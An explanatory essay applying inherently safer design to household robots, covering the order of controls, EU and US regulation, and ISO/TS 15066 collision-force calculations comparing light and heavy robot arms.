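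Companies may not adopt a safer design even when it saves money. Kletz described Higee, a compact rotating machine for separating liquids, which could halve the cost of distillation equipment. Around 1990, very few of these machines were in use, even at the company that invented them. Managers doubted that rotating equipment was reliable, and distillation was such a small part of a project's total cost that the saving didn't seem worth the risk of delay. A robot maker with a proven heavy arm and an untested light one might keep the heavy one for similar reasons.

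### When the useful property is the hazard

Phosgene was only an intermediate in making Dow's product, but the hazard of gasoline is harder to remove because customers buy gasoline to burn it. Hendershot, in an article for AIChE (2012), finds it difficult to imagine a way of making gasoline that eliminates the fire hazard, and accepts that the property that makes a material dangerous may also make it useful.

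A refinery can hold less gasoline at any one time and use safer components, such as pumps without the seals that tend to leak. Equipment and procedures must then control the remaining hazard by keeping the fuel contained and away from flames. Kletz asked only that designers "make a low inventory one of our aims", not that they ban large stocks. In the past, they had mostly accepted whatever amount the design happened to require.

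The same argument applies to a robot. An arm has to be strong enough to lift things, just as a knife has to be sharp enough to cut, but the task justifies only as much strength or sharpness as it needs. Any excess adds danger without doing useful work, like the unreacted cyclohexane that circulated through the plant at Flixborough.

This surplus is harder to avoid in a general-purpose robot than in a refinery. Engineers can size a refinery's tanks for the products it makes, but a robot uses the same arms for every task, so they must be strong enough for the most demanding one. A robot that can carry a large pot of pasta water is just as strong, and therefore just as dangerous, when it fetches a packet of pills.

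Changing the task can remove a hazard. Hendershot describes a company that used to ship in ethylene oxide, a hazardous raw material, and store it in a large tank. It built its new plant next door to the supplier and received the chemical by pipeline, which removed the need for shipping and storage. Similarly, a tap over the stove could fill the pasta pot, and the robot could lift the pasta out in a basket, so nobody would have to carry the water. If the portions are small, the lighter robot's 1 kg payload is enough. This makes the robot less general, because it can cook pasta this way only in a kitchen with the right tap and basket.

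Hendershot recommends that designers ask whether they can eliminate a hazard, then whether they can reduce the damage it could do, and then whether either change has created a new hazard. The third question matters here because a basket of pasta drips near-boiling water, which could land on someone's foot or make the floor slippery. A tray under the basket would catch most of it. Hendershot turns to passive, active and procedural measures only after these questions, to deal with whatever danger is left.

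### What EU law requires of machine makers

For machines sold in Europe, the order of controls is a legal requirement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until that date, a 2006 directive governs new machines. Dealers can keep selling machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before then.

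The regulation requires manufacturers to follow three steps "in the order given". First, they must eliminate hazards or, if that isn't possible, minimize risks through design. Next, they must protect people against the risks they can't eliminate. Finally, they must inform users about the remaining risks, including any need for training or protective equipment. These are essentially the steps of ISO 12100, and Certifico's *Essential Health and Safety Requirements* lists the European version of that standard alongside them.

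What the regulation requires depends on what "possible" means. A manufacturer can eliminate the hazard of a knife by building a robot that can't hold one. But the regulation also requires a machine to be fit for its function, and the manufacturer decides what that function is. If it includes chopping vegetables, the robot needs the blade, and the manufacturer has to address the risk in other ways. If current technology can't fully meet a safety requirement, the regulation requires only that the design come as close as it can. Neither provision specifies how much usefulness a manufacturer must give up for safety, so a manufacturer can make the gasoline argument under the law too.

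Several requirements will be hard for general-purpose robots to meet. Manufacturers must consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as the intended use. A machine must not drop or throw anything it is holding, which is difficult when a gripper is carrying a wet plate. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, such as making a two-legged robot fall over.

Machines that operate with some autonomy and can change their behaviour through learning must also not act "beyond [their] defined task and movement space". The manufacturer of a welding arm can define both quite precisely. But if a robot accepts open-ended instructions, someone has to decide how broad a "task" can be, because the requirement rules out very little if "housework" counts as one.

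The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that change their own behavior through machine learning. A guardrail that kept learning after the sale would probably need this assessment if the manufacturer relied on it to protect people. A lighter arm would not need it, so manufacturers have a practical reason to reduce hazards in the hardware first.

In July 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law under which the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The rest of the regulation still applies from January 2027. Eurogip, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, expects manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

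Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the change leaves workers without AI-specific protection for two years. The delay is real, but moving machinery out of the AI Act didn't cause it. The same law postponed the Act's high-risk rules for other products, such as lifts and toys, to the same date in August 2028. Their concern about uncertainty over the new requirements is stronger, because the Commission must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act but has not yet settled the details.

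The Machinery Regulation might not cover home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, as a robot with Wi-Fi probably would. The regulation doesn't define "household appliance", and it's unclear whether a machine that cooks, cleans and helps people out of chairs is one. The regulation would cover a restaurant's kitchen robot, but an identical robot sold to a family might come under the rules for electrical or radio products instead.

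## Objections to the order of controls

Most safety engineers accept the order of controls as a default: remove a hazard if possible, then guard against it, and rely on rules and warnings last. Most objections are to treating it as more than a default, as when a company calls its product "inherently safer" without saying what it is safer than, or a government writes the order into law.

### Safer for whom, and from what?

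In 2010 the Center for Chemical Process Safety wrote a definition of inherently safer technology for the US Department of Homeland Security. Sandia National Laboratories uses it in its course slides. Under this definition, anyone who calls a technology inherently safer has to name the alternative, the hazards being compared, where those hazards are, and who could be hurt. Even the safer option "may not be safe enough to meet societal expectations".

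One of Sandia's exercises involves a site where one party wants a large storage tank and another wants two smaller ones, because the worst leak would then be half as serious. A leak from a smaller tank doesn't spread as far, so a place on the edge of the old danger zone would now be outside it. But someone close to the tanks could be in danger from a leak in either one, so having two may increase their risk.

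The kitchen robot has the same problem. *Inherently Safer Approaches to Plant Design*, by Mansfield and Cassidy, describes a study sponsored by Britain's Health and Safety Executive and suggests scoring each alternative as +, 0 or − against the original design. The table shows these scores for the robot with 6 kg arms against the one with 30 kg arms.

| Who could be hurt, and how | Lighter arms |
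|---|---|
| The cook, if an arm hits them | + |
| The cook, if the robot is holding a knife | 0 |
| A toddler, if the robot spills one pan of hot water | + |
| An older person who leans on the robot to stand up | − |
| The owner, who now has to carry the large pan | − |

"Remove the hazard first" doesn't rank these rows by importance, so a designer can't use the order of controls to choose between the two robots. That is a real limit, but someone else can still test a relative claim once the manufacturer has named the hazard, the place and the people. Some comparisons are also one-sided. If the robot only fetches medicine, both minus signs disappear and the lighter arms are simply better, but this is rare for a general-purpose robot.

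### Less hazard can mean more risk

Sandia warns that an inherently safer design doesn't necessarily lower risk. If a plant replaces one large gas cylinder with many small ones, less gas can escape from any one of them. But workers have to connect and disconnect cylinders more often, and gas can leak at the connections. A change can also make a rare accident worse. A vessel strong enough to contain everything inside it will be at a higher pressure if it does burst.

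Sandia also asks its trainees to compare crossing a country by land with taking a commercial flight. The airliner has far more hazards. It carries tanks full of fuel and cruises at 970 km/h at an altitude of 10.3 km, where there is too little oxygen to breathe. Each kilogram on board has nearly 80 times the kinetic energy it would have in a car at 110 km/h. Yet the passenger is much less likely to die on the flight than on a drive of the same length.

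Airlines manage this with active and procedural measures such as trained crews, air traffic control and constant inspections. Mansfield and Cassidy accept that a plant can reach the same level of safety through good staff, good management, engineered safety systems or a less dangerous process. They prefer to start by making the process less dangerous because the added systems and management controls "can and do fail". A family kitchen has no maintenance department and nobody with a pilot's training, so it lacks most of what makes a very hazardous machine acceptable in aviation. The comparison is more encouraging for a strong robot in a warehouse with trained staff.

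### One trip with 5 kg, or five trips with 1 kg

The kitchen robot's 1 kg carrying limit creates the same difficulty as the small cylinders. To move 5 kg of groceries across a busy kitchen, this lighter robot has to pass the same people five times, while the heavier one can do it in one trip.

Let p be the chance of an accident on each trip, and let S₅ and S₁ be the severity of an accident with the 5 kg and 1 kg loads. If p is small and the same for both robots, the expected harm is

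one trip with 5 kg: p × S₅

five trips with 1 kg: 5p × S₁

The limit reduces risk only if S₁ is less than a fifth of S₅. For example, if an accident with the large load causes 100 units of harm, an accident with the small load must cause fewer than 20. At exactly 20 the limit makes no difference, and above 20 it makes the kitchen more dangerous.

The severity of a blow from the arm depends much more on the arm than on the groceries it is carrying. At a given speed, the combined mass of arm and load can serve as a rough measure of severity.

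| Robot | Arm plus load | Trips | Risk compared with one 5 kg trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier arm, 5 kg load | 35 kg | 1 | 1.0 |
| Heavier arm, limited to 1 kg | 31 kg | 5 | 4.4 |
| Lighter arm, 1 kg load | 7 kg | 5 | 1.0 |

Limiting the heavier robot to 1 kg loads more than quadruples the risk, because the limit takes only 4 kg off a 35 kg moving mass and adds four trips. A carrying limit helps against this hazard only if the designer uses it to build a lighter arm.

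Even then, the lighter robot only breaks even. That result assumes that harm is proportional to energy, which probably overstates the harm from mild bumps, since people can take them without injury. But it may understate the harm from small amounts of hot water. A small pan can scald a toddler badly, quite possibly more than a fifth as badly as a large one, so five small pans could be worse than one large one.

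A lighter load may also be easier to control. If that halves the chance of an accident per trip, the break-even point rises from 20 units to 40. A robot that waits until the kitchen is empty can make five trips with little risk to anyone. Adding up expected harm also treats five bruises as equal to one injury five times as bad, but many families would prefer the bruises and would choose the lighter robot even at break-even.

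A designer should work out how many trips a carrying limit would require before setting it. But these objections don't justify going straight to a guardrail without first trying to make the arm itself safer.

### Who chops the onions?

A chemical company can remove a hazard from its site by paying another firm to make the product. Sandia lists this as a way to eliminate a hazard but labels it "risk transfer", because the dangerous process continues somewhere else. The 2010 definition requires decision makers to consider whether a change moves risk from one group of people to another.

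If a robot can't hold a knife, its owner has to do the chopping. If everyone's injuries count equally, the restriction reduces harm only when the robot would hurt people more often, or more seriously, than owners hurt themselves. People often cut their fingers in kitchens, and general-purpose robots have done too little chopping for anyone to know how they compare. If robots become very good at chopping, keeping knives away from them could increase the total number of injuries.

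But the owner was already chopping onions before the robot arrived, so the restriction leaves them no worse off. They also know about the risk and mostly bear it themselves, whereas a robot with a knife could injure a child who had no say.

This reply is less convincing when people buy a robot because they can't do a task safely themselves. Limiting the robot's strength then shifts the risk to the people least able to handle it. An owner with weak wrists may end up carrying the pasta pot that the robot can't lift. If the robot can't help someone out of a chair, a relative may have to do it and could hurt their back.

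Moving a risk can also be an improvement. A family that buys chopped onions moves the cutting to a factory, much as a firm moves a risk by paying another firm to make a chemical. The onions cost more, but neither the owner nor the robot needs a knife to chop them, and fixed guards in the factory can keep hands away from the blades.

### How strong is the evidence for the order?

Visual Expert, a website on human factors, describes the order as a useful rule of thumb that almost everyone applies, but "not a scientific principle". The number of steps also varies by author, from three to six, which suggests that the order did not come from measuring how well each step works.

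Good evidence is hard to collect because companies have seldom applied the order deliberately. For the British study, researchers searched the published literature and interviewed chemical and nuclear companies in the early 1990s. Mansfield and Cassidy report that few of the companies' design practices included inherent safety. Many safety studies began only at the detailed design stage, when it was too late to change the process. The inherently safer plants that did exist were probably designed that way for other reasons, such as cost.

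This makes success stories difficult to interpret. Dow's phosgene plant in Portugal became much safer, but Dow made several changes at once. Nobody ran a second plant with the original chlorine pipeline and the best possible alarms, so we can't tell from this case how much better the inherent measures were than the alternatives.

A more modest reading of the order needs less evidence. Laughery and Wogalter, in *The Safety Hierarchy and Its Role in Safety Decisions*, describe it as a priority scheme in which designers give "first consideration" to removing or reducing a hazard. This doesn't imply that a redesign is always better than a guard, a claim that the comparison with flying would disprove.

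Designers have a practical reason to consider inherently safer design first, because early decisions are hard to reverse. Mansfield and Cassidy cite an estimate that up to 80% of a process plant's cost can be committed by the time engineers have drawn the conceptual flowsheet. A robot maker that considers the weight of the arms first can still add a guardrail later, but it can't take 24 kg out of each arm once the robot is finished.

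### The US dispute over safer alternatives

Requiring companies to consider safer designs is much more contentious than advising them to. In 2017 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told refineries, chemical plants and paper mills to study safer technologies. The first Trump administration repealed the requirement in 2019, before any plant had to comply. The Biden administration restored it for refineries and chemical plants in 2024, with a compliance date of 10 May 2027, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. In February 2026 EPA proposed to repeal it again for existing plants.

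According to the proposal, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the 2024 rule requires refineries and chemical plants in the strictest of the agency's three safety programmes to evaluate inherent, passive, active and procedural options. The rule places further duties on 662 facilities: refineries that use hydrogen fluoride in the alkylation process, plants within a mile of another refinery or chemical plant, and plants that have had an accident since their last hazard review. These must assess whether inherently safer designs are practicable. They must then adopt at least one passive measure or something at least as protective, which can be a combination of alarms and procedures, so even these facilities can keep the hazard.

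EPA puts the cost of all the evaluations and assessments at about $45 million a year, and the cost of carrying out the changes at $169 million. Its proposal would end both requirements for existing plants. New processes would need only an evaluation, but this would apply in every industry the strictest programme covers.

EPA argues that plants are already becoming safer without the rule. Reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, and about 72% of the 662 facilities had no reportable accident between 2019 and 2023. EPA also says owners are usually best placed to decide when a safer technology makes sense. It would rather inspect plants that have accidents and require changes there.

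However, EPA's own figures partly support the 2024 rule. The 662 facilities make up about 6% of all registered facilities but had 27% of the accidents that affected people or property outside the site between 2014 and 2023. Their accident rate per facility was about six times that of the other facilities. The gap is somewhat inflated because a recent accident is one way a plant gets onto the list, but the rule was still aimed at roughly the right places.

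The trend in accidents is also disputed. *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years. This could be consistent with EPA's figures, which count a wider range of accidents and end in 2023.

Hydrogen fluoride is the hardest case. EPA describes it as lethal at 30 parts per million and acknowledges that refineries have successfully switched to alternatives, such as sulfuric acid. But modifying or replacing a unit can cost $50 million to $900 million, and EPA worries that requiring changes would discourage owners from seriously considering expensive options, even where those would work best. It also found that six of the 43 refineries accounted for 89% of the accident costs over ten years, and concluded that most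 of the others manage the risk well. Ten years is a short time to judge the risk of a rare disaster, though, and a refinery with a clean record can still store enough of the chemical to cause one.

Several states and localities already have similar rules. In 2019 EPA found that their accident rates were no lower than the national rate, and used this to justify the first repeal. It later decided that it could not draw a conclusion from so few accidents. New Jersey, whose programme was central to the comparison, had at most two a year in the relevant industries.

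EPA was right to be cautious. Suppose a state normally has two accidents a year, and a new rule halves that. The state should then have about five accidents over five years instead of ten. But a state whose rule did nothing would also have five or fewer about 7% of the time, by chance. Counting accidents also misses much of what inherently safer design is for. A plant that sharply cuts its stock of hazardous chemicals might have just as many reportable leaks, but the worst of them could do far less harm.

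Opponents of the repeal mostly point to the damage that accidents still cause. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* counts more than 2,800 incidents and 113 deaths at regulated facilities since 2004. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Weakens Safeguards, Putting Millions of People at Risk* (2026) makes a similar case on behalf of workers, first responders and people who live near the plants. These figures show that the problem is serious, but not that requiring plants to study alternatives would reduce it. Nobody has been able to measure the effect of such a requirement nationally, because no plant has yet had to comply with either version of the federal rule.

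EPA received about 31,000 comments on its proposal. In August, Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) forecast a final rule before the end of the year and advised companies to keep following the existing rules until then. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) says the final version will probably be challenged in court, as each earlier one was.

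The industry's most convincing argument is about timing. Beveridge & Diamond explain that companies told EPA in earlier rounds that studying alternatives is much more useful for a new plant than for an existing one, which may be too expensive to change. Mansfield and Cassidy's 80% estimate supports them, and EPA's proposal would keep the duty for new processes. For robots, the same argument favours an early review. A company planning its next home robot, like one designing a new plant, can still change the arm's mass before equipping a factory to build the robot.

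## Moving mass, stiffness and compliance

A lighter arm hits less hard, but how much less depends on which part of the body it hits and whether that part is free to move. Engineers estimate this with a simple collision model from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the model step by step in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They report that its limits on the force and pressure allowed on each part of the body passed unchanged into ISO 10218-2:2025, the current safety standard for industrial robot applications.

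### A collision in 19 milliseconds

The model replaces the robot with one solid block, the person with another, and the flesh between them with a spring. The robot's block has its effective mass, meaning the mass a person feels when a given point of the robot strikes them. ISO/TS 15066 estimates this from M, the total mass of the moving parts, and m_L, the mass of the load:

m_R = M/2 + m_L

This gives 6/2 + 1 = 4 kg for the lighter kitchen robot and 30/2 + 5 = 20 kg for the heavier one.

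Suppose the lighter robot's arm is moving at 1 m/s, with 2 joules of kinetic energy, when it hits a cook in the chest. The specification gives the chest an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, meaning that each millimetre of compression takes another 25 newtons. The arm slows down and the cook's body speeds up until both are moving at about 0.09 m/s. At that moment the chest is compressed by about 12 mm and the force is at its peak. About 0.2 joules of kinetic energy remain, and the other 1.8 joules have gone into compressing the chest.

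The same reasoning works for any two masses. The energy that goes into the flesh is ½μv², where v is the speed of the impact and μ is the "reduced mass" of the pair:

μ = 1/(1/m_H + 1/m_R)

Here m_H is the effective mass of the body part. A spring of stiffness k with a peak force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives

F = v√(μk)

For the cook's chest, F is about 300 N, roughly the weight of a 30 kg object. The derivation of this formula in ISO/TS 15066 assumes that the robot and the person don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any bounce could happen.

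In the model, the force on the chest peaks after 19 milliseconds. Real impacts are only a little slower. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, swung a metal pendulum at volunteers' upper arms and thighs, and the force took 28 to 41 milliseconds on average to peak. A guardrail that needs four seconds to process an image can't help once contact has begun, and even a fast sensor and brake have very little time to act. Once contact has begun, the outcome depends mostly on speed, mass and stiffness.

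### The chest, the hand and the trapped hand

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values for twelve body regions. The table applies some of them to both kitchen robots at 1 m/s. The limits for a brief blow are twice those for sustained pressure, except on the face and skull, where the specification allows no increase.

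| Body part | Effective mass | Stiffness | Lighter robot | Heavier robot | Limit for a brief blow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 302 N | 577 N | 280 N |
| Abdomen | 40 kg | 10 N/mm | 191 N | 365 N | 220 N |
| Hand | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 198 N | 209 N | 280 N |
| Face | 4.4 kg | 75 N/mm | 396 N | 520 N | 65 N |

A lighter arm protects the trunk far more than it protects a free hand. The heavier robot hits the chest 91% harder than the lighter one does, but the hand only 6% harder. The reduced mass of two colliding bodies is always less than the mass of the lighter one, so for a free hand it can't exceed 0.6 kg. Even an infinitely heavy robot would produce only 212 N, because the hand gets knocked aside before it can absorb much energy. Both robots far exceed the limit for the face at this speed.

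But a hand in a kitchen often isn't free to recoil. If the arm pins it against the dishwasher rack, for example, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the hand's effective mass as infinite, which makes the reduced mass equal to the robot's effective mass. The peak force then rises to about 550 N for the lighter robot and 1,220 N for the heavier one. The lighter arm more than halves the force on a trapped hand, but even 550 N exceeds every limit in the specification.

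The model also leaves out the motors. If the arm doesn't detect the hand, it keeps pushing after the initial impact, with a force that depends on how strong the motors are. A very light arm with powerful motors could pass the impact calculation and still crush someone's fingers.

ISO/TS 15066 is unclear about which force limit applies to a trapped hand. One of its definitions puts every contact with a trapped body part under the lower limit, which is 140 N for the hand. Another applies that limit only if the force lasts for an extended time. If a robot pins a hand for a fifth of a second and then backs off, an engineer could defend either 140 N or 280 N as the limit.

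Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, tested the practical effects of this confusion on four commercial robot arms. The free-hand formula would allow these arms to move at about 1.25 m/s. Kirschner and colleagues didn't test that speed on a trapped hand because they expected the force to exceed their measuring device's 500 N limit. They used the trapped-hand formula instead, which lowered the speeds to between 0.28 and 0.40 m/s and should have kept the force within 280 N. At the test position nearer the robot's base, the four arms produced 289, 316, 368 and 427 N.

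The specification's formula gives Franka Emika's arm an effective mass of 5.5 kg. A more accurate calculation, based on the arm's actual posture, gave 2.9 kg, which permitted a higher speed and raised the measured force to 413 N. Kirschner and colleagues think an accurate prediction of the force would also need to include how quickly the robot senses contact and how far it travels while braking.

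They report the opposite error for a person's back, where the model mostly overestimated the force. I'd be

 cautious about that result, because the speeds they list for those tests look too low. For the Franka arm, the formula allows about 0.95 m/s against a trapped back, but the listed speed is 0.40 m/s, which would reduce the force by itself.

Kirschner and colleagues recommend measuring forces instead of calculating them. They estimate that checking three contact points against two body parts takes more than five hours, and an engineer has to repeat the work whenever the setup changes. This is inconvenient in a factory, but a general-purpose robot picks up a different object every few minutes, so nobody could measure every combination in advance.

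### Whose pain set the limits?

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers slowly pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until the pressure began to hurt. The force limits for blunt contact, including the 140 N limit for the chest, have weaker support. They are preliminary values estimated from earlier literature, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022).

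Behrens and colleagues tried to replace the limits in ISO/TS 15066 with measurements on 112 healthy people of working age. In the impact tests, they swung a padded pendulum at each volunteer, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said it hurt. The limits they propose for a brief blow are much lower than the specification's for the trunk, but similar for the hand.

| Body part | ISO/TS 15066 | Behrens and colleagues |
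|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 110 N |
| Abdomen | 220 N | 90 N |
| Back of the hand | 280 N | 250 N |

If the new figures are right, the lighter robot at 1 m/s reaches almost three times the chest limit, and the heavier one more than five times. That strengthens the case for light arms, because a lighter arm helps most in impacts to the trunk.

Behrens and colleagues set these limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, the same percentile used for the specification's pressure limits. At that force, three quarters of people would feel at least slight pain. They also assumed a workforce that is 70% male. Women had lower thresholds at many of the places tested on the body, so a limit for a typical household would have to be lower.

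Pain doesn't necessarily mean injury, however. None of the volunteers was injured, and Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force that first causes pain. By that rough ratio, the lighter robot hits the chest with almost enough force to cause a bruise, and the heavier robot with much more than enough.

These impact tests included no children and no one over 67. Han and colleagues tested only men, aged 19 to 32, because too few women applied. Results from healthy workers may not apply to an 85-year-old with thin skin and brittle bones, or to a toddler whose face is level with the gripper.

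A small child's lower mass also changes the collision. If the lighter robot hits a 12 kg toddler at 1 m/s, both move off at about 0.25 m/s. With the heavier robot, they move off at about 0.63 m/s, which could easily knock the child over. The contact limits don't cover injuries from hitting the floor.

The ISO (2025) standard excludes consumer products, service robots that the public can reach, and robots that lift or transport people. The ISO (2016) specification doesn't apply to non-industrial robots either, although it suggests that its principles can be useful elsewhere. A home robot maker can use the formula, but meeting the factory limits wouldn't show that the robot is safe around a family.

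### Crash tests with robot arms

Much of this research began with car-safety equipment. In the 2000s the German Aerospace Center developed a lightweight arm with a torque sensor in every joint. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger measured its impacts at a standard automobile crash-test facility and reported the results in *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing*. The tests indicated a very low risk of serious injury. They also suggested that a robot of any mass, moving not much faster than 2 m/s, would not seriously injure a head that was free to recoil, at least by the measures that car engineers normally use.

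In the collision model, extra robot mass adds little force to a head impact once the robot's effective mass is well above the head's. The head has an effective mass of 4.4 kg, so the reduced mass can't exceed 4.4 kg however heavy the robot is. Increasing the robot's effective mass from 20 kg to infinity raises the peak force by only about 10%. Haddadin's *The Role of the Robot Mass and Velocity in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* reports further tests in which robots weighing 15 to 2,500 kg struck a mechanical head.

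The reassuring result doesn't apply to a head against a wall, and its main measure, the Head Injury Criterion, is designed for brain injury. Haddadin also found that robots moving at typical speeds can break bones in the face. Park, Haddadin and colleagues add in *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics* that criteria based on impact force and head acceleration miss bruises and cuts, which are probably the injuries a household would see most often.

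### Taking mass out of the arm

Building the arm from thinner or lighter parts reduces its effective mass, but with diminishing returns, because the effective mass includes only half the arm's mass but all of the load. Halving the heavier robot's moving mass to 15 kg would cut its effective mass from 20 to 12.5 kg and the force on the chest from 577 to about 490 N. Thin links also bend more under a heavy pot, which makes the gripper's position less precise.

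A designer can also reduce the effective mass by moving the motors closer to the robot's body. Suppose an arm swings from the shoulder and hits someone with its gripper, 0.8 m from the shoulder. A 1 kg motor at the wrist, 0.7 m from the shoulder, adds about 0.77 kg to the effective mass. At the elbow, halfway along the arm, it adds 0.25 kg, and at the shoulder it adds almost nothing. Moving a motor from the wrist to the elbow doesn't change the result of the specification's formula, because the total moving mass stays the same.

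Tendon drives use cables to carry force from a motor to a distant joint, much as tendons carry force from the forearm muscles to the fingers. Cables add little weight, but they stretch, rub and wear, so the joint is harder to position accurately and needs more maintenance.

Gearing can matter even more than the weight of the parts. Gears let a small, fast motor produce a large turning force, but they also make the joint harder to push, because they multiply the rotor's inertia there by the square of the gear ratio. A rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² and a gear ratio of 100 adds 1 kg·m² at the joint. To someone hit by the arm half a metre from the joint, this feels like an extra 4 kg, as much as the lighter robot's entire effective mass. With a ratio of 10, it feels like an extra 0.04 kg.

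A joint is "backdrivable" if a person can easily push it back. Lower gearing makes a joint easier to push back but also weaker, because the same motor with a tenth of the gear ratio produces a tenth of the turning force. The designer has to fit a larger motor or accept a smaller payload. A backdrivable arm also tends to sag when the power fails, which is dangerous if it is holding a pan, so it may need brakes.

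Researchers at Stanford University tried to combine strength with low inertia. Zinn, Khatib and colleagues (2002) proposed an arm that greatly reduces the resistance a person feels but can still make fast, precise movements. Stanford University's *Human Friendly Robot Design* describes pairing a powerful, elastic actuator with a small, quick one at the same joint. The large actuator does the slow, heavy work and the small one makes rapid corrections. In a version that combined air-powered artificial muscles with small electric motors, the researchers cut the effective inertia tenfold. They acknowledge that using two technologies makes the robot more complex.

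A tenfold cut in the arm's share of the heavier kitchen robot's effective mass, from 15 to 1.5 kg, would reduce the total from 20 to 6.5 kg, most of which would be the 5 kg pot it carries. The force on the chest at 1 m/s would fall from 577 to about 370 N, still above the specification's limit.

### Springs, soft joints and padding

Compliance is how easily a joint, skin or gripper gives way under force. A designer can add it by putting a spring between the motor and the link it moves. *Optimization and Fail Safety of Antagonistic Actuation for pHRI* explains that when a robot with a soft joint hits someone, the inertia of the motor's rotor doesn't immediately reach the link. The person at first feels only the inertia of the link and its load.

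The spring makes the arm less precise. Suppose the kitchen robot's shoulder has a spring with a stiffness of 100 N·m per radian, and the arm is extended to 0.8 m. A 1 kg load makes the gripper droop by about 6 cm, and a 5 kg load by about 31 cm. The controller can correct for this by turning the motor further, but only once it has the load's weight. A soft arm also tends to wobble after it stops, so the robot has to wait before setting down a full glass.

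The spring also stores energy, which grows with the square of the load. In this example, it stores 0.3 joules with the 1 kg load and 7.7 joules with the 5 kg load. If the heavier load slips out of the gripper, the spring can throw the arm upwards with almost four times the energy the lighter robot's arm has at 1 m/s. Pagliarani and colleagues add that recoil in soft robots can make the contact surface move differently from the way the controller commanded.

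Variable-stiffness joints let a robot be soft during fast movements, when a collision would be worst, and stiff during slow, precise ones. One design has two motors pull against each other through springs, like the biceps and triceps. This adds a motor and weight, and the joint can get stuck in its stiff setting, where it no longer softens a collision during fast movements.

Software can imitate compliance without springs. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that makes an arm respond to a push as if it had less mass, and tested it in simulation. They aimed to let the robot work faster within the same contact limits. But this is an active measure that has to sense the contact and respond within a few hundredths of a second, whereas a physical spring starts to deflect at once, even if the computer has crashed.

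Padding lowers the stiffness in the formula instead of the mass. If the lighter robot's arm is covered with foam as stiff as the chest (25 N/mm), the combined stiffness of the foam and a free hand is about 19 N/mm, down from 75 for the hand alone, so the peak force halves from 198 to 99 N. Against the chest, the force falls by only 29%, from 302 to 213 N. Padding therefore helps the hand most, where a lighter arm helps least, so a designer has good reason to use both.

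The foam has to be thick enough not to compress fully on impact. In the same example, a blow to the chest compresses it by about 9 mm on the lighter robot and 16 mm on the heavier one. A 10 mm layer on the heavier robot would compress fully, and the chest would take the rest of the blow without cushioning. Thick padding makes it harder for the robot to reach into a dishwasher, and foam used in a kitchen has to withstand grease, heat and cleaning.

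Padding also spreads the force over a larger area. Zanella and colleagues calculate that increasing the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the permissible speed when pressure is the limiting factor. The benefit disappears if the robot hits someone with a narrow tool instead of its padded forearm.

### Sprout, NEO and the Figure AI lawsuit

Some current humanoids combine several of these measures. Fauna Robotics' *Fauna Sprout* (2026) describes a robot for developers that is 1.07 m tall and weighs 22.7 kg. It has soft outer panels, few places where a finger could get caught, and backdrivable motors with conservative limits on their turning force. The company matched the motor and gearing to each joint instead of using oversized parts, which saved weight. It also says it was hard to make such small, light arms capable of useful work. It chose simple grippers with a single movement, and software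 limits their fingertip force to 12 N.

Sprout is light for a humanoid, but its whole body moves when it walks. At 1 m/s it has about 11 joules of kinetic energy, slightly more than the arm of the heavier kitchen robot at the same speed. Sprout's soft panels and yielding joints should make a bump much milder than this comparison suggests. Measured contact forces would be better evidence of a bump's severity than the robot's weight.

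1X's NEO takes a similar approach with tendon drives and a soft suit, but it is much stronger, and its light construction protects people less when it is carrying something. It can reportedly carry 25 kg, which would make its effective mass at least 25 kg even if its arms weighed nothing. If that load were rigid and hit someone's chest at 1 m/s, the model predicts a force of at least 620 N, more than for the heavier kitchen robot. A softer load, such as a basket of laundry, would produce less force.

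Zanella and colleagues warn that people may assume a robot is safe because its maker designed it to work near humans. Under the 2025 standard, only a particular application can count as collaborative, not the robot alone, since even a padded arm can injure someone if it is carrying a kitchen knife.

In November 2025 the former head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes full-size humanoid robots, sued the company. He alleged that it had fired him after he warned that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Figure AI denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Force tests like those by Kirschner and colleagues, run at the speeds the robots actually use, could help determine whether his warning was correct.

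## Speed limits and separation distances

In the collision model, force is proportional to speed, so halving the heavier kitchen robot's speed halves the force on the cook's chest. Halving its moving mass helps much less, because force grows only with the square root of the reduced mass. Slowing the robot also requires no new parts, but every task takes longer.

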